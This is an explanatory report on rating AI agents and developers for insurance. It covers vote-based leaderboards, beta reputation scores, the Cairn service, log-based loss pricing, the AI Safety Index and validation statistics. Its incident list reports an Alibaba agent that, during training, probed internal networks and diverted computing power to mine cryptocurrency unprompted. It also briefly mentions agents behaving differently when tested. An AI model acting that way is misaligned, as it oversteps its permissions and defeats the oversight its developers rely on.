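A single score per model predicts results less accurately when two models are similar. When their answers are nearly identical, voters judge them on the few details that differ, so the better model wins more often than the scores predict. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against shared opponents.

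Across all pairs of versions of one model, votes were as lopsided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. A version predicted to win 70% of votes would therefore win 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so someone choosing between unrelated models can ignore it. But an insurer deciding whether an update has improved an agent should compare the two versions directly.

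That comparison takes more votes than the table shows, because related versions also tie more often. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions were ties, so a rater would need about 690 votes to get 385 that pick a winner. Even then, the result would show only which version voters prefer. Most voters can't check whether a quoted refund policy exists, and they lose nothing if it doesn't.

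### Success rates from a handful of transactions

A completed transaction is closer to real use. Suppose one agent has succeeded in 5 of 5 jobs and another in 95 of 100. Their raw success rates are 100% and 95%, but few buyers would trust the first agent more. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, scores them as

score = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The first agent gets 6/7, or 0.86, and the second gets 96/102, or 0.94. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, which is the same as shrinkage towards one-half with a K of 2. It assumes that every success rate is equally likely at the start, then updates on the record. This produces a beta distribution, which also gives a range around each score. The 95% range is 0.54 to nearly 1 for the first agent and 0.89 to 0.98 for the second, so the first may still be better.

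One-half is a poor starting point for services that almost always work. An agent with 98 successes in 98 jobs scores 0.99, which implies one failure per 100 jobs. If similar agents fail once in 10,000 jobs, that score is far too harsh. A rater who has data on similar agents should start from their average.

### Cairn, where agents rate what they use

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a rating service they built on this formula. Agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. Software for the coding agent Claude Code can automate this. After a tool call, a small language model reads the call and part of the result, then scores it from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Ratings from inspection alone get half the weight of ratings from direct use.

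Cairn makes two changes to the beta formula. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, and the service shrinks the result towards 0.5 a second time, using a weight of n ÷ (n + 3), where n is the remaining weight of the ratings. For the two agents above, if all their ratings arrived today, the scores would be:

| Record | Beta score | Cairn score today | After 3 days without ratings | After 30 days without ratings |
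|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The fast decay suits tools that can break overnight, but it limits how much evidence a service can accumulate. A service that gets ten ratings a day never has more than about 43 ratings' worth of evidence, so its score levels off at about 0.95 even if it never fails. Cairn can therefore warn an agent that a tool has stopped working this week, but it can't distinguish a tool that fails once in 1,000 calls from one that fails once in 100,000.

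The shrinkage also limits the damage any one rater can do. A single rating of 0 moves an unrated tool only from 0.5 to 0.458. Cairn returns a confidence figure with each score, so users can tell an unrated tool from an average one. It leaves tools with very low confidence out of its recommendations, but two fresh ratings are enough to pass the confidence threshold.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with dishonest agents. For agents that sometimes gave wrong answers, the final scores came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. This held while most raters were honest. When agents that gave every peer a 0 were almost as numerous as honest agents, nearly all the honest agents ended up with bad ratings.

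The system's accuracy also depended on how agents used the scores. When they chose partners at random, it identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct). When they dealt only with agents above a minimum score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because suspect agents no longer got the work that would have exposed them. An insurer that rejects every applicant below a threshold has the same problem, since it never learns which rejections were mistakes. It could find out by covering a few of those applicants with low limits.

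Cairn's live record is still small, with 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each. In a search test based on past tasks, the tool an agent had used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the rate fell to 34%, so an agent may not see the warnings it most needs.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes those agents received (0.03, where 1 is perfect), but agreed closely with a second model's ratings (0.85). Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for the model's judgement of quality. The study has no data on whether agents with low ratings go on to fail more often.

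### An open registry with few protections

Under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries, anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate the agent, even without having used it. More than 98% of the ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve*. A large number of ratings can also come from few people. Xiong and colleagues found that 76 reviewers had submitted all 29,444 ratings on one of the three blockchains.

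The standard doesn't fix a scale. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while hundreds of entries record an agent's revenue in dollars. An unfiltered average of these numbers is meaningless, and a single entry can move it almost anywhere. The agent with the most feedback has 1,552 ratings that average 99.9. By the formula in Xiong and colleagues, one rating of about −77,395 would lower that average to 50. Submitting a rating typically costs about 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. If the registry accepted only values between 0 and 1 and used the beta formula, a single rating of 0 would lower the agent's score by less than 0.001.

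Users can choose which reviewers to count, but this may leave them with few or no ratings for many agents. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated accounts. Excluding those reviewers would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum without a valid rating, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The flags depend on signs such as a shared source of funds, so some flagged reviewers may be honest. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry by mid-May 2026.

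An insurer could still use ratings from clients it recognises if each rating comes with proof of payment. For most agents, the insurer would have to run its own tests.

### Tests in place of loss history

Trout and colleagues call test scores "quasi-actuarial data" and match each kind of test to a different question. Standard benchmarks compare systems but are too general to price a particular deployment. Performance evaluations, which simulate the deployment's ordinary work, estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do harm, gives an idea of how costly a failure could be. For systems of several agents, chaos testing introduces faults to see whether they spread. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly and note that some standards already require quarterly testing.

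Insurers should be wary of test results that developers publish. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Almost all the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

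Even with reliable tests, an insurer has to put a price on a failure. Yuan, Wei and colleagues did this for a simulated economy in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026). An AI agent carried out office tasks such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, a program checked the results, and fixed rules converted failures into losses. The 68,058 task runs provide plenty of data on failures, but how realistic the losses are depends on the rules.

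### From an agent's log to an expected loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a more detailed conversion that starts from the log of an agent's actions. It has five steps:

1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting.
2. Score how irreversible the action is, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. Multiply this by a weighted sum of four other features: how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it.
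3. Combine the action scores into a session score, R, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the most dangerous ones.
4. Convert R into a chance of failure, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
5. Multiply that chance by the cost of a failure, after allowing for the deductible, the policy limit and any doubt about whether the agent was responsible.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent takes ten actions to repair software that reads dates and then update a company's live database. Editing the software scores 0.081, and the database update, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. The other eight actions score 0, so the average is 0.070. R is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621, or 0.290, which gives a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. A loading for expenses and very bad outcomes brings the premium to $12,324.

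This result depends heavily on how many actions count as "most dangerous". The example counts only the single worst action, but the paper's general description averages the worst fifth, which would be two actions out of ten. With that definition, the expected loss falls to about $3,800 and the chance of failure to 13%, which is below the example's 15% threshold for stopping the agent before the database update.

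### How good is the evidence?

In the paper's simulation of 25,000 sessions, charging one flat price per product gave an average pricing error of $17,700, and using the logs reduced it to $569. But the simulation first draws a chance of failure for each session and then generates both the log and the correct price from it, so the log contains the information that determines the correct price, plus some noise. The result shows that the method can recover a risk that is visible in the log, but real logs may not show it as clearly.

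A test on 5,000 real logs from coding agents was much less favourable. When one run failed and another succeeded, the score rated the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on which tools the agent had used reached 65.8%. The paper defends its score as easier to explain to customers and claims adjusters. That is an advantage in a dispute over a claim, but it doesn't make the price more accurate.

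The paper also applied the method to 1,000 real coding logs to decide which sessions a person should review. Reviewing 18.8% of them reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to $3,069. Stopping every session that used a dangerous tool affected 25.7% of all sessions and left that average loss at $5,018. These losses came from the paper's own rules, not from insurance claims. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but could see the suggested labels while checking them. In the same audit, the reasoning behind the loss was fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

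The paper presents its results as evidence about which pricing and review policies work better, not as final insurance rates. On this evidence, an insurer could use the scores to decide which sessions to review, but should not set premiums from them until it has claims data to calibrate them against. It would also need to recalibrate the scores for each type of work. In customer service, an agent may fail by taking too few actions, so a refund agent that wrongly refuses every request might look very safe on a scale designed for coding.

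### When a test failure rate carries over to deployment

Suppose the newer refund agent makes 3 wrong payments in 1,000 simulated requests. The insurer has to establish several things before it can use that rate for pricing.

The tested system must have the same model, instructions, tools, permissions and human checks as the system in service. It must also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

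The test requests must resemble real ones, or the insurer must adjust for the difference. If an agent fails on 0.1% of simple requests and 2% of disputed ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 1.05%, but the rate in service is about 0.2% if only 5% of real requests are disputed. The insurer can correct for this if it records results by type of request and knows the mix in service. Long conversations need separate tests because, as Trout and colleagues warn, an agent's refusals often weaken by the tenth message.

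An insurer can't convert red-teaming results into a frequency in the same way. If testers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts to trick the agent into paying them, the insurer still doesn't know how many customers will try or how skilled they will be.

Finally, the insurer needs to know what share of failures lead to incidents. A wrong payment may be too small for anyone to claim, or a supervisor may reverse it. The older refund agent's service record can help estimate this share. Suppose the agent fails 20 of 10,000 simulated requests, or 2,000 per million, and has had 2 incidents per million real requests. That is one incident for every 1,000 failures predicted from the test. If the newer agent fails 30 of the same 10,000 requests and its failures are just as likely to become incidents, its estimated rate is 3 incidents per million.

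Because the three counts (20 failures, 30 failures and 24 incidents) are subject to chance, that estimate has a 95% range of about 1.5 to 6 per million. The range would be wider if the two firms differed in how well they catch mistakes, so the insurer should check for this before relying on the estimate.

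## Grading developers on their practices when outcomes are scarce

Tests and votes rate systems that already exist. A buyer choosing a supplier for several years also wants to know how the developer will handle its next model, which nobody can test yet. Practice grades are meant to help with this. They cover, for example, whether a developer looks for dangerous abilities before release, who can stop a launch, and how employees can report concerns.

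### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It chose nine companies based on their positions on Arena's leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier models, and aimed to cover North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

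The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. The last column shows how much one indicator would count towards the total if all the indicators in a domain had equal weight:

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Share of total per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds | 4.2% |
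| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future systems | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Whistleblowing policy | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing how models should behave | 1.7% |

Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, dropping one point per letter. A plus or minus moves a grade by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains.

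The weights in the table are only a guide, because the reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. They grade the companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or which indicators they relied on.

Equal weights would produce odd results. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so together they would make up 12.5% of the total, over six times the share of a company's entire incident record.

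### The new indicator on incidents

The summer edition added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on military use of AI and one on major safety incidents. The incident indicator lists serious events reported in public and describes how the company responded. The entries are very different from one another:

- DeepSeek left a database with over 1 million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet.
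- During training, an Alibaba agent probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so.
- Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths of their sons.
- A jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, with penalties of $375 million.
- Hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral.

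The list mixes a verdict, allegations, a failure inside a laboratory and a crime against the rated company. The Meta verdict was about its platforms in general, and before the trial Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the case. The indicator also doesn't adjust for how much the systems are used.

If indicators and domains are weighted equally, the incident indicator has little effect on the overall score. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so it makes up 1/54 of the score. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain only 0.07 points overall. If a reviewer based half of the domain grade on incidents, the gain would be 0.33. The institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with good benchmark results, so some reviewers probably gave incidents more than a ninth of the domain weight. But readers can't find out how much a company's incident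 record affected its grade.

### What the letters hide

Anthropic has the highest overall score, 2.66. Its six domain grades are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, in the order of the table above. Converting them back to numbers gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 0.11 higher. The same calculation gives a result below the published score for all nine companies, with gaps ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai. The institute appears to round down to a letter grade, since rounding to the nearest letter should make some of the results too high. Anthropic's overall grade fits this. Its score of 2.66 is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the Index gives it a C+.

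Rounding scores down to letter grades creates differences that mean little and hides others that may matter. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28, just below the boundary for a C+. The institute now gives it a C in its table, the grade that Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but still calls it a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind also has a C, with a score of 2.01. The three leading companies all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute says OpenAI leads.

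An F loses the most detail of any grade because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has an F in five domains and a D− in the sixth, which would average 0.12 if each F counted as 0, but its published score is 0.33. It is better to use the numerical scores than the letter grades, and to ignore very small gaps, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Which changes since winter are real?

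The overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) can be set beside the new ones:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
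| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

Some of these changes may come from changes in the rating process rather than in the companies' practices. One reviewer, Robert Trager, is new. If a new reviewer graded a company one full point lower than the others in every domain, its overall score would fall by 0.14 with seven reviewers per domain, or by 0.25 with four. With equal weights, the two new indicators have a smaller effect. A company that did two points worse on them than on the other seven would lose about 0.07.

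The changes for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are well within that range, and Z.ai's could be too. The falls for xAI and DeepSeek are too large to fit within it. With four reviewers per domain, xAI's score would have dropped only from 1.17 to 0.88 even if the new reviewer had failed it in every domain. The new indicators could not have lowered the score much further, because xAI already had an F in Current Harms.

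That still doesn't show that xAI and DeepSeek became less careful, because the returning reviewers may have become stricter. The four governance indicators did not change between editions, but xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F on governance, and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a D−. In Risk Assessment, whose indicators also stayed the same, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek dropped to an F, while Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+. It is unlikely that so many companies got worse in the same half-year. The reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable, or lost patience with companies that publish little.

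Meta's rise is smaller but more convincing, because it went against this trend. The other seven companies lost 0.22 on average, so Meta gained 0.44 relative to them. Its grade improved in four domains, and the institute points to specific changes, such as a more detailed safety framework. A stricter panel could not explain the rise, though a reviewer with an unusually good opinion of Meta could explain part of it.

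The institute could settle much of this without naming the reviewers. It could publish the range of grades for each company and domain, and ask reviewers to regrade a few evidence sheets from the previous edition, just as exam boards reuse questions to check whether their standard has changed. If the old sheets got lower grades the second time, the standard would have become stricter.

### A checklist for safety frameworks

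In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI assessed only the safety frameworks of twelve developers, using 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks, including when it would pause development.

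Each criterion gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that partly addresses it gets 25%, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75%. A firm commitment scores higher than vague wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The criteria have fixed weights and fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

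Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop these practices. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean Anthropic does a third of what is needed to be safe.

They also worked out what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, commits to annual external audits and has a dedicated risk committee. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. Each of these practices scores 90%. Taking the best score on every criterion gives 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analysing them, 54% for treating them and 75% for governance, so the overall score is

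(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 54%

That is three times the median, which weakens the excuse that better frameworks are impractical. Copying would not help with looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, since no developer scores above 10% on that.

The 54% is probably somewhat too high, however, because picking the best of twelve scores also picks out the cases where the researchers judged too generously. They admit that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp, and they give G42 25% for internal audit in one place and 10% in another. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. The paper discloses this, but a rater should preferably leave such a client out or have someone else score it.

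### How well the two ratings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | Index rank | Framework rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With n companies, it is

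1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

This correlation is high, but it is based on only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 would agree this well or better, so two unrelated ratings would do so about 4% of the time. Two of the gaps in the framework scores are also tiny, at 34% against 33% and 21% against 20%. Depending on which company ranks higher in each of those pairs, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.

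The two ratings are not independent either. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both ratings.

Research on corporate sustainability ratings offers a way to examine the remaining disagreement. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The agencies' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.54. The researchers traced the disagreement to three causes:

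- scope, when raters consider different subjects (38% of the disagreement)
- measurement, when raters assess the same subject in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits (56%)
- weight, when raters attach different importance to the same subjects (6%).

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead over Google DeepMind to their narrower scope. They consider only the text of frameworks, while other ratings also count research and technical reports. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because the Index grades safety frameworks separately and Google DeepMind is ahead there too, with a C to Meta's C−.

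Weighting alone could explain the disagreement. Google DeepMind scores 27% on treating risks, against 20% for Meta, and Meta does slightly better on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would come out ahead. The documents also differ, because both companies have updated their frameworks since the checklist ratings. Similarly, the checklist used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the Index reviewers graded after its revision of February 2026. Having both sets of raters score the same versions would show how much of the disagreement is due to measurement.

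### Expert judgement or fixed weights

Expert judgement is useful because no checklist can cover everything. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the Index reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what former staff may say about their employer. A checklist of policy features would not have included this. Experts can also give a single alarming fact the weight it deserves, even if it falls under only one of 37 indicators.

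The drawback is that nobody else can reproduce the grade. Suppose a company deserves a B (3.0) for its benchmark results and an F for its incident record. A reviewer who puts 80% of the weight on benchmarks gives it 2.4, and one who puts 30% on them gives it 0.9. The published average is 1.65, a D+ if rounded down, which matches neither reviewer's grade. The company's grade could change next year solely because the reviewers changed their weights.

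With fixed weights, anyone can repeat the calculation and a developer can see exactly what would improve its score. Stelling and colleagues also publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so readers can dispute a single judgement without rejecting the whole rating. The weights are still a matter of opinion, since SaferAI chose them according to what it thought important.

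Some comparisons depend less on the weights than the debate suggests. In the published letter grades for all six domains of the Index, Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI, OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta. No set of weights would therefore reverse their order.

Weights do matter further down the ranking. Without Current Harms, xAI's letter grades would average 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai, so it would move from seventh to fifth. Rounding makes its lead over Alibaba Cloud doubtful, but a rater should still test several reasonable sets of weights and report which positions change.

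A sensible compromise is to have experts grade each indicator separately, combine the grades using published weights, and let the experts adjust the total by a limited amount if they give a written reason. Users could also apply their own weights. For example, an insurer covering AI agents that handle refunds has little use for indicators on a company's plans for superhuman AI or on whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

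### When a company discloses nothing

Raters must also decide what to do when there is no evidence on a practice. Suppose a rating has 20 equally weighted criteria, and a developer has published enough for the rater to score 8 of them, at 50% on average. If the rater gives the other 12 criteria zero, the developer gets 20%. If the rater leaves them out, the developer gets 50%. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the developer's unpublished practices.

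The framework assessment counts missing items as failures, which is reasonable for a document meant to tell outsiders what the company will do. This also rewards openness. If the developer in the example disclosed a ninth practice worth only 25%, its score would rise from 20% to about 21%. If the rater left out missing items, the same disclosure would lower the score from 50% to 47%, giving the developer a reason not to disclose it.

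A company's silence is weaker evidence about its internal practices. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. A company might have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Norms also differ between countries. Voluntary public commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies often follow government standards, including drafts that aren't yet in force. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they don't mistake a different system for an absence of safeguards.

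The Index has no fixed rule for scoring missing information, and its reviewers disagreed about how to treat it. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The lack of reports is only weak evidence in their favour, since a company where staff are afraid to speak would also have none. But an F suggests that the reviewers found evidence of bad governance, and they may have found almost no evidence of any kind.

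xAI shows how silence can affect a grade more than once. It had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one. The reviewers therefore had less evidence about its internal practices, and answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. xAI's grade in that domain fell from a C to a D, and its governance grade from a D to an F. Part of its decline may reflect the missing answers rather than worse practices.

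If a practice consists of publishing something, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, raters should count not publishing it as a failure. For internal practices, they should give a range of grades and state how much of the evidence is missing. An insurer can also require the developer to supply the missing evidence as a condition of cover, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

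### Promises or conduct

The framework assessment accepts developers' promises as stated. Stelling and colleagues leave out research papers and the reports that accompany new models, partly because a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, so counting publications could give them an unfair advantage. Promises are also useful to a rater with few outcomes to go on, because they exist before anything has gone wrong. Some are enforceable under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

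A developer can score well for its promises even if they are badly designed, such as a danger threshold set far too high, or if it fails to keep them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. It scores 75% on the checklist for its commitment to protect whistleblowers, while the Index gives it an F for governance as a whole. The two results measure different things, but a buyer who saw only the first would get a very favourable impression of xAI.

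Developers can also withdraw promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. A rating based on promises should fall when a developer weakens or drops one, and the checklist is well suited to detecting such changes because it compares the wording of successive versions.

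The Index gives more weight to conduct, which lowers xAI's ranking. xAI has published a safety framework and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have not, but xAI ranks below both, mainly because of its F in Current Harms. The reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. Conduct is the more direct evidence, but graders depend on journalists, courts and former employees to reveal it, often after the harm has occurred.

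Raters could list each of a developer's commitments that has a date or a visible result, such as publishing test results with every new model or commissioning an annual audit, and record whether the developer met it. A developer that made few commitments but kept them would then score higher than one that ignored its own impressive framework. Raters could do this without waiting for incidents, and they would get new evidence several times a year as developers released models or reached annual deadlines. The record would not cover commitments that apply only in an emergency, such as a pledge to pause, because a developer may never have had to honour them.

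## Testing whether a rating predicts later outcomes

A practice grade or an estimated incident rate describes what a party has done so far. To find out whether it predicts later outcomes, testers must record the rating, wait, and compare it with what happens. They make most of their mistakes before they see the first outcome.

### Fixing the terms in advance

Suppose an insurer has predicted next year's incident rate for six refund agents and wants to know whether its predictions are any good. Before the year starts, it should:

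1. Save the ratings with their date, and ignore any later corrections.
2. Define the outcome, including which events count, how serious they must be and which source will supply them.
3. Set the period, and decide how to measure each agent's use during it.
4. Choose a baseline, meaning a prediction that anyone could make without the rating.
5. Choose the measure of success and a way to express its uncertainty.

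An insurer that defines the outcome after the incidents occur can dismiss those that contradict its ratings as too minor, perhaps without noticing. It should count incidents by the date they occurred, and wait a few months after the test period ends before counting, because some are reported late. A longer period includes more incidents, but if a typical model lasts 8 months, a two-year test would mostly measure how well today's rating predicts the behaviour of other models.

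The simplest baseline predicts the group's average rate for every agent. A baseline that is harder to beat predicts that each agent will repeat last year's rate. If an elaborate rating predicts outcomes no better than last year's rate does, the insurer doesn't need it.

### Order, separation and level

Rank correlation measures whether the rating put the parties in the right order. The rates below are invented, and are per million requests:

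| Agent | Predicted rate | Rank | Later rate | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2.0 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3.0 | 4 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 5.8 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6.0 | 6 | 4.6 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's formula, used earlier to compare two practice ratings, gives

1 − 6 × 8 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.77

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 37 of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well, so a worthless rating would do so about 5% of the time. The rating also beats the simple baseline, with an average squared error of 1.3, compared with 3.2 for an insurer that predicted 2.9 for every agent.

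Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether an agent had a serious incident during the year. The usual measure is then the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one party with an incident and one without, in which the party with the incident had the worse rating. Suppose D and F had serious incidents:

| | A (none) | B (none) | C (none) | E (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
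| D (incident) | right | right | right | wrong |
| F (incident) | right | right | right | right |

The rating is right in 7 of the 8 pairs, so its AUC, or area under the curve, is 0.875. A coin toss would average 0.5, and a perfect rating would score 1. The curve plots the share of bad agents the insurer catches against the share of good ones it wrongly rejects as it gradually lowers the highest predicted rate it will accept.

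Neither measure depends on whether the predicted rates are the right size. That is calibration, and an insurer needs it to set prices. Suppose it sorts 300 agents into three grades of 100:

| Grade | Predicted chance of a serious incident | Expected number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 2 | 4 |
| Medium risk | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| High risk | 10% | 10 | 20 |

The grades are in the correct order, and the AUC is 0.68, counting pairs within a grade as half right. The AUC would be the same if the insurer had predicted 4%, 10% and 20%. But there were 34 incidents instead of the predicted 17, so the premiums were half what they should have been. If the predictions were right and the agents fail independently, chance would produce that many incidents less than once in 1,000 such years. A buyer who only wants to pick the safer agent could use these grades as they are, but the insurer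 would have to double its predictions before setting premiums.

### What credit ratings have achieved

Credit ratings show what a rating can do when it has decades of outcomes behind it. S&P, one of the three big rating agencies, publishes the share of companies in each grade that go on to default. Its long-run averages since 1981 are roughly:

| Grade | Default within a year |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0% |
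| AA | 0.02% |
| A | 0.05% |
| BBB | 0.15% |
| BB | 0.6% |
| B | 3% |
| CCC or lower | over 25% |

Default rates have risen with each step down S&P's rating scale, and a company rated B has been about 20 times as likely to default as one rated BBB. S&P summarises how well its ratings separate defaulters from other companies with the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. For defaults within a year it has averaged a little over 0.8, so the AUC is about 0.9. These are S&P's own figures, but outsiders can check the number of defaults because a missed bond payment is hard to hide.

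Calibration has been much less stable. About 1% of the companies rated below BBB defaulted in 2007, and about 10% did in 2009. Anyone who assumed the 2007 rate would hold would have been wrong by a factor of ten, although companies with weaker grades still defaulted more often than those with stronger ones. AI raters should expect the same problem, because a change that affects all agents, such as a new kind of attack, could multiply every incident rate and leave the order of the agents much the same.

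### Cybersecurity ratings and later breaches

Cybersecurity ratings are a closer comparison, because breaches are less visible than defaults and victims may prefer not to disclose them. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan an organisation's systems from outside and turn the results into a score.

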